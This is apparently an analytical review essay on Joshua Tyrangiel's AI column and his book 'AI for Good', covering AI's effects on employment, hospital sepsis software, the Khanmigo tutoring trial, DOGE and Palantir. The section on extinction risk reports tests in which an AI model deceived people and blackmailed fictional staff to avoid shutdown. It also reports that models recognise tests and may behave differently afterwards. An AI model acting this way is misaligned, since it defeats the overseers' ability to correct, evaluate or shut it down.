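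Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment in summer 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, so that they would not mistake a general downturn for an effect of AI. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to either group or to earlier summers. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

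Both findings could be correct. A graduate who cannot get a first job as a programmer and works in a shop instead is missing from the Stanford count of young programmers but is not unemployed. The unemployment rate would not reflect that graduate's loss.

It is also far from the crisis the younger economists fear. The US workforce is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs meant one more unemployed person, the rate would be just under 5%. The calm forecast Tyrangiel passed on in 2024 has so far held up nationally, but the period his later sources worried about has barely started.

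### Company power and the example of social media

By 2026 Tyrangiel was speaking less about particular laws and more about who would decide how people use AI. He told Isaacson in May that if the public leaves that decision to the companies that make the technology, the likely result is a great deal of automation, with the profits going to those few companies. He compared this with social media, where most people stood by while others made the decisions. He told KIRO 7 that social media companies had promised too much and had taken people's money and attention without caring much about society. He thought young people's scepticism about AI was justified and would force companies to build better products.

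It is not obvious how public pressure would do that. Patients and pupils do not choose the software that their hospital or school buys, and most people who disliked social media companies kept using them. A hospital system or a state government can put conditions in a contract, so public pressure would probably have to work through such buyers or through law. The executives who privately wanted Congress to act understood the problem better, because a company that shows restraint loses ground to its competitors.

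Tyrangiel tries to "separate the tech from the tech companies", which is hardest with Palantir. He called its work "almost comically dull" and quoted the company's chief architect describing its staff as plumbers. Isaacson then raised New Orleans, where facial-recognition cameras had made it possible to follow people around the city. Tyrangiel said that people naturally reject such a system if nobody has involved them or explained how it might benefit them. But some would object however well the city explained it, because they do not want the police to have that power. He accepted that people cannot be expected to trust institutions that use AI against them, and that good technology does not help if those in charge do not want government to work.

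### Whether he answers the case for extinction risk

Tyrangiel's main complaint about predictions of extinction is that they make people stop listening. In the May interview he blamed the heads of AI companies for saying that AI will either cure cancer or "doom human existence". He may be right about the effect on audiences, but that doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

In the serious version of the warning, disaster is a real danger but not a certainty. Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher who runs Anthropic, took this view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Developers train models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce traits that nobody intended. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude sometimes deceived people or blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. A far more capable system with such traits,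 acting on its own, might do irreversible harm. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, so some readers will discount what he says.

That objection applies much less to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also found that models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them. A model that can do this might behave well in a safety test and differently afterwards. The experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

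Someone who rejects this argument needs a reason, such as that AI will stop improving well short of the necessary abilities, that developers will learn to control what training produces, or that people will notice a dangerous system in time to stop it. Tyrangiel does not argue for the first. He told KIRO 7 that progress was still accelerating and that there was limited time to shape the technology.

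He came closest to an answer when Isaacson asked whether machines would remain our partners or eventually leave us behind. "We have to dictate which way we want it to go," Tyrangiel replied, and he noted that in every use they had discussed, AI informed or alerted a person who made the decision. Leaving the decision to a person is a good rule for a hospital alarm, which can only alert a doctor. But the researchers are worried about systems that act without human approval, and about whether people will still be able to control them. Tyrangiel assumes that they will, so he does not accept the researchers' conclusion, but he does not answer their argument for it.

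Tyrangiel's own account of business makes it harder to assume that a human will stay in the loop. If competition drives companies to cut staff against their better judgement, it could also drive them to stop requiring human approval, which is slow and costs money.

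## How the column ended and how critics received the book that followed

The column seems to have ended in 2024. Chafkin dates it to 2023 and 2024, which roughly fits the original offer of a year of columns. Tyrangiel was still writing for the Post in June 2024, when he interviewed Tim Cook, and he joined The Atlantic as a staff writer in 2025. Neither he nor the newspaper appears to have announced the column's end, and the exact date and reason are not public.

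Soon afterwards, on 26 February 2025, Jeff Bezos, the owner of the Post, told staff that the Opinions section would champion personal liberties and free markets and would not publish opposing views on them. He argued that a newspaper no longer needed to offer every view because the internet already did. David Shipley, who had commissioned Tyrangiel's column, resigned the same day, according to Axios' *WashPost opinion editor resigns after Jeff Bezos announces changes to Opinion section* (2025). Shipley told his writers that he had wanted a "broader, pluralistic place", according to an NPR report in WBHM's *Jeff Bezos’ revamp of ‘Washington Post’ opinions leads editor to quit*.

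Some writers left because of the change. TheWrap's *Eugene Robinson Leaves the Washington Post* reports that Robinson, a political columnist who had been at the Post for 45 years, gave it as his reason for leaving. No source says the same of Tyrangiel, and if Chafkin's dates are right, the column had stopped at least two months earlier. WBHM reports that in October 2024, before the change, Bezos blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president, and more than 300,000 people cancelled their digital subscriptions within days. Nobody has connected that with Tyrangiel's departure either.

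### From column to book

Simon & Schuster published *AI for Good* on 12 May 2026. For the book, Tyrangiel kept looking for people who use AI rather than people who sell it, an approach he had chosen early in the column. The book has four parts, on schools, a hospital, government, and a scientist trying to understand her son.

Barrett (2026), in *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, compares Tyrangiel's approach to that of Michael Lewis, whose genial narrators learn about a complicated world as they go. He adds that Tyrangiel does not try to explain in any detail how AI works. That is a drawback in a book that covers both language models and data-integration software. The book's extra length gave Tyrangiel room to include many disappointments.

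### Sepsis alarms at the Cleveland Clinic

The book's strongest numbers come from the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system based in Ohio that uses software to help detect sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, and Tyrangiel says it kills about 350,000 Americans a year. Doctors often miss it at first because it looks like a cold or dehydration. The clinic connected the software to every incoming patient's records. The software sorts patients into three levels of risk and beeps when sepsis may be present, and a doctor then decides what to do.

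Deaths from sepsis fell by about 40%. Barrett gives the period as 2021 to 2024, but Tyrangiel told Isaacson in the May PBS interview that the fall was 41% "over the course of a year" and amounted to a thousand lives. The difference matters because much else can change in a hospital in three years. If the count started in 2021, the unusual strain on hospitals during the pandemic may have made the later figures look better.

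Tyrangiel does not credit the software with the whole improvement. The clinic was also training its staff to watch for sepsis, and doctors may have been more alert because they knew software was checking for it. To separate these effects, the clinic would have had to give some wards only the training and others both the training and the alarm. Without that comparison, the software might account for most of the improvement or very little of it.

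The sepsis software also raises many false alarms, which take up nurses' and doctors' time. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics education project that reviewed the book, the software had not reached its target of 90% accuracy. Even if it were right about 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without it, many alarms would be false. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had sepsis, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. That could still be worthwhile, since checking a false alarm takes a few minutes and a patient can die if sepsis is missed. But staff may start to ignore the alarms if about two in three are false.

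Other projects at the clinic had less effect or were less dramatic. Two doctors had spent about seven years on AI-assisted heart scans, but Ethics Unwrapped notes that very few of their colleagues were using the method when the book came out. A program that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes reduced burnout, according to a study Barrett mentions. The clinic also worked with Palantir on software that predicts when beds will become free, and Tyrangiel said this had cut emergency room waits by 90 minutes.

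Isaacson was a little disappointed and said a Hilton hotel could install something like the bed software. Tyrangiel agreed that these were evolutionary improvements. When the economist Melissa Kearney made a similar point at an event in June, Tyrangiel replied that AI laboratories encourage people to expect a revolution because they have products to sell, according to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From “AI for Good”* (2026). His reply is fair, and a shorter wait in an emergency room is worth having, but such improvements are far more modest than remaking the whole US government, which was Tyrangiel's phrase two years earlier.

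### Khanmigo in the book and in a trial

In an early 2024 column, Tyrangiel called Khanmigo the best model for developing AI for the public good, but he had become less enthusiastic by the time he wrote the book. It describes how hard Khanmigo was to build. OpenAI's model was unreliable at elementary mathematics and invented facts and sources for them, and correcting it produced new hallucinations. Khan Academy then tried the tutor in 53 school districts with 65,000 students.

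Khanmigo impressed the adults but not most of the students. Tyrangiel found a group of eighth graders "wildly unimpressed", and one said it was nothing like an actual teacher. A superintendent in Indiana told him that many pupils did not know how to ask it questions. Sal Khan himself said that self-motivated children were benefiting, but others were not engaging and some only wanted the answers. Yet districts kept signing up, and Chafkin quotes Tyrangiel's comment that "the marketplace has rendered its own verdict." That verdict reflects the views of the administrators who buy the software, not those of the children in his chapter.

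*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) supplied the comparison the column had lacked. The study covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, with one or two of the three grades in each school chosen at random. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available, in the daily remedial sessions they already attended. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

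The scores of pupils assigned to Khan Academy rose slightly more than those of other pupils, by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year, when they practised more. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.06 would move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 past about two others. The average tutoring programme raises scores by about 0.3, or twelve places, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a pupil each year, while this programme cost about $15.

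Little of the gain can be confidently credited to the AI. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar benefits for each hour of practice. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they got something wrong. Most messages were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

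In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan argued that 0.14 was the better measure. He described it as the gain among pupils who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low estimated it by scaling up the result for everyone assigned to Khan Academy, to allow for pupils who had caught up and left. They avoided comparing only those who stayed, because the pupils helped most would be missing. Khan is right that 0.14 is more relevant for a pupil who takes part all year, and that beating other software is harder than beating nothing. But the figure covers the exercises and the tutor together, so it does not show that Khanmigo itself helped.

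He accepted that pupils had used the tutor infrequently, and said Khan Academy had rebuilt its classroom product so that Khanmigo takes part in practice without being prompted. There is early reason for caution, because when Khan Academy set the chat window to open by itself in January 2026, during the trial, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The full redesign goes further, but it came too late to be tested in the trial.

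Barrett asks whether a model built only to teach algebra and basic physics would do better than an adapted ChatGPT. It might make fewer mistakes, but the Tennessee pupils' main difficulty was not asking for help, which a more accurate tutor would not change. He also suspects that high-achieving pupils would be doing well anyway. The trial could not test this because it included only pupils who were behind. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a tutor, but that most students do not use it that way.

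Tyrangiel was more impressed by how teachers used Khanmigo. A chemistry teacher in Indiana, whose pupils had been tuning out her lectures since the pandemic, gave it her lesson plans and a list of her classroom materials, then used it to turn most of the lectures into group experiments. In *Everything You’ve Heard About AI Is Missing the Point*, Tyrangiel recalls the class as joyful. Oreopoulos and Low did not study this use, so the evidence for it is still anecdotal. It does avoid the problem they found, because a teacher preparing a lesson already knows what to ask.

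### Government after the column

The government chapters return to the subject of the March 2024 column and describe the least success. Danny Werfel, who ran the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) under President Biden, wanted to use AI to find tax evasion and make filing easier. He knew the risk of bias because a 2023 study had found that biased algorithms led the agency to audit Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others. Werfel resigned on the day of Trump's second inauguration, with little of the plan in place.

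Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur and early Pinterest employee, joined DOGE hoping to improve the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Tyrangiel had wanted the government to begin. Lavingia concluded that DOGE's staff were there "to not build software", and he lost the job after 55 days. Ethics Unwrapped quotes Tyrangiel calling most of the people DOGE sent to the IRS "dilettantes or vandals".

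According to the same review, the one clear success in these chapters is in East Lansing, Michigan, where the city put cameras on its recycling trucks. Software compares what falls in with a database of items that don't belong, and the resident gets a postcard or an email explaining what to leave out next time. This small project worked because the task is narrow, anyone can check the result by looking in the bin, and the worst outcome of a mistake is an annoying postcard. Decisions about food benefits or veterans at risk of suicide have none of these advantages.

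### Kristy Johnson's recordings

Chafkin and Barrett both single out the chapter on Kristy Johnson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her son Felix has a rare genetic condition that causes epilepsy, autism and intellectual disability. He does not speak, but he makes sounds that Johnson believed carried meaning. She collected families' recordings of children like him, with the parents' judgement of what each sound meant, and used AI to look for patterns linking the two.

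The method depends on the parents being right, because the model learns only from their judgements. At best, it could tell a teacher or a stranger what a parent would have understood, which would still mean a great deal to a child whom only two or three people can interpret. Johnson's team has made progress, but Tyrangiel writes that a translation device is "a ways off" and that Felix still depends on his parents and caregivers.

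### The reviews and the dispute over Palantir

The reviewers agree on most of these facts but disagree about their significance. Barrett, who discloses that Tyrangiel was his boss for five years at Bloomberg Businessweek, is the most favorable. He welcomes the reporting as an antidote to exaggerated coverage but warns buyers to be careful. Chafkin praises the prose but finds the argument so predictable that AI could have written it, and expects managers and consultants to love the book. Ethics Unwrapped examines the cases one by one and does not find them convincing evidence that AI does much good.

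That last criticism is a little harsh on Tyrangiel, who reported the weak results himself. Simon & Schuster also warns on its page for the book that "success is not guaranteed". But the subtitle, about people who use AI to "fix things that matter", leads readers to expect more than hopeful attempts, which is what most of the cases are, apart from the sepsis programme.

Chafkin and Barrett both object to how Tyrangiel treats Palantir. He opens the book with the late-night video that first interested him in AI, in which General Perna describes the vaccine software at a Palantir conference. Chafkin, who has written a book about Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, thinks the company seems out of place beside nurses and teachers, because it also provides software for the Trump administration's immigration raids. Barrett makes the same point. Tyrangiel dismisses the question of whether Palantir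 belongs under "AI for good" as "kind of trivial", which Barrett calls a misstep.

The vaccine operation is also an odd example with which to open a book about AI. The publisher's description presents AI as essential to the operation's success, but some of the people who ran it deny that AI played a role, according to Ethics Unwrapped. The disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, since the software mainly brought records together.

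Tyrangiel defended Palantir in the May interview, describing its work as only data plumbing. He thought the left disliked the company because Thiel supports Trump, and the right because it had challenged established military contractors. The name, taken from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, did not help its reputation.

This is a reasonable description of the software, and it is useful to anyone who imagines something more sinister. But Chafkin and Barrett object to what the government does with the software, and well-organized records help an immigration raid as much as a vaccine delivery. Tyrangiel's own account of DOGE supports their objection. He concluded from it that "tools reflect the intentions of whoever's holding them", and if so, it matters who Palantir's customers are.

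A hospital could reply that its bed software harms nobody and shortens the wait for people in pain. It can also set strict contract terms for its patients' records. But it has no say over Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, and its fees help support the company. Neither reviewer says whether the Cleveland Clinic should have bought from someone else. Tyrangiel was well placed to address that question because he had watched the software in use there.
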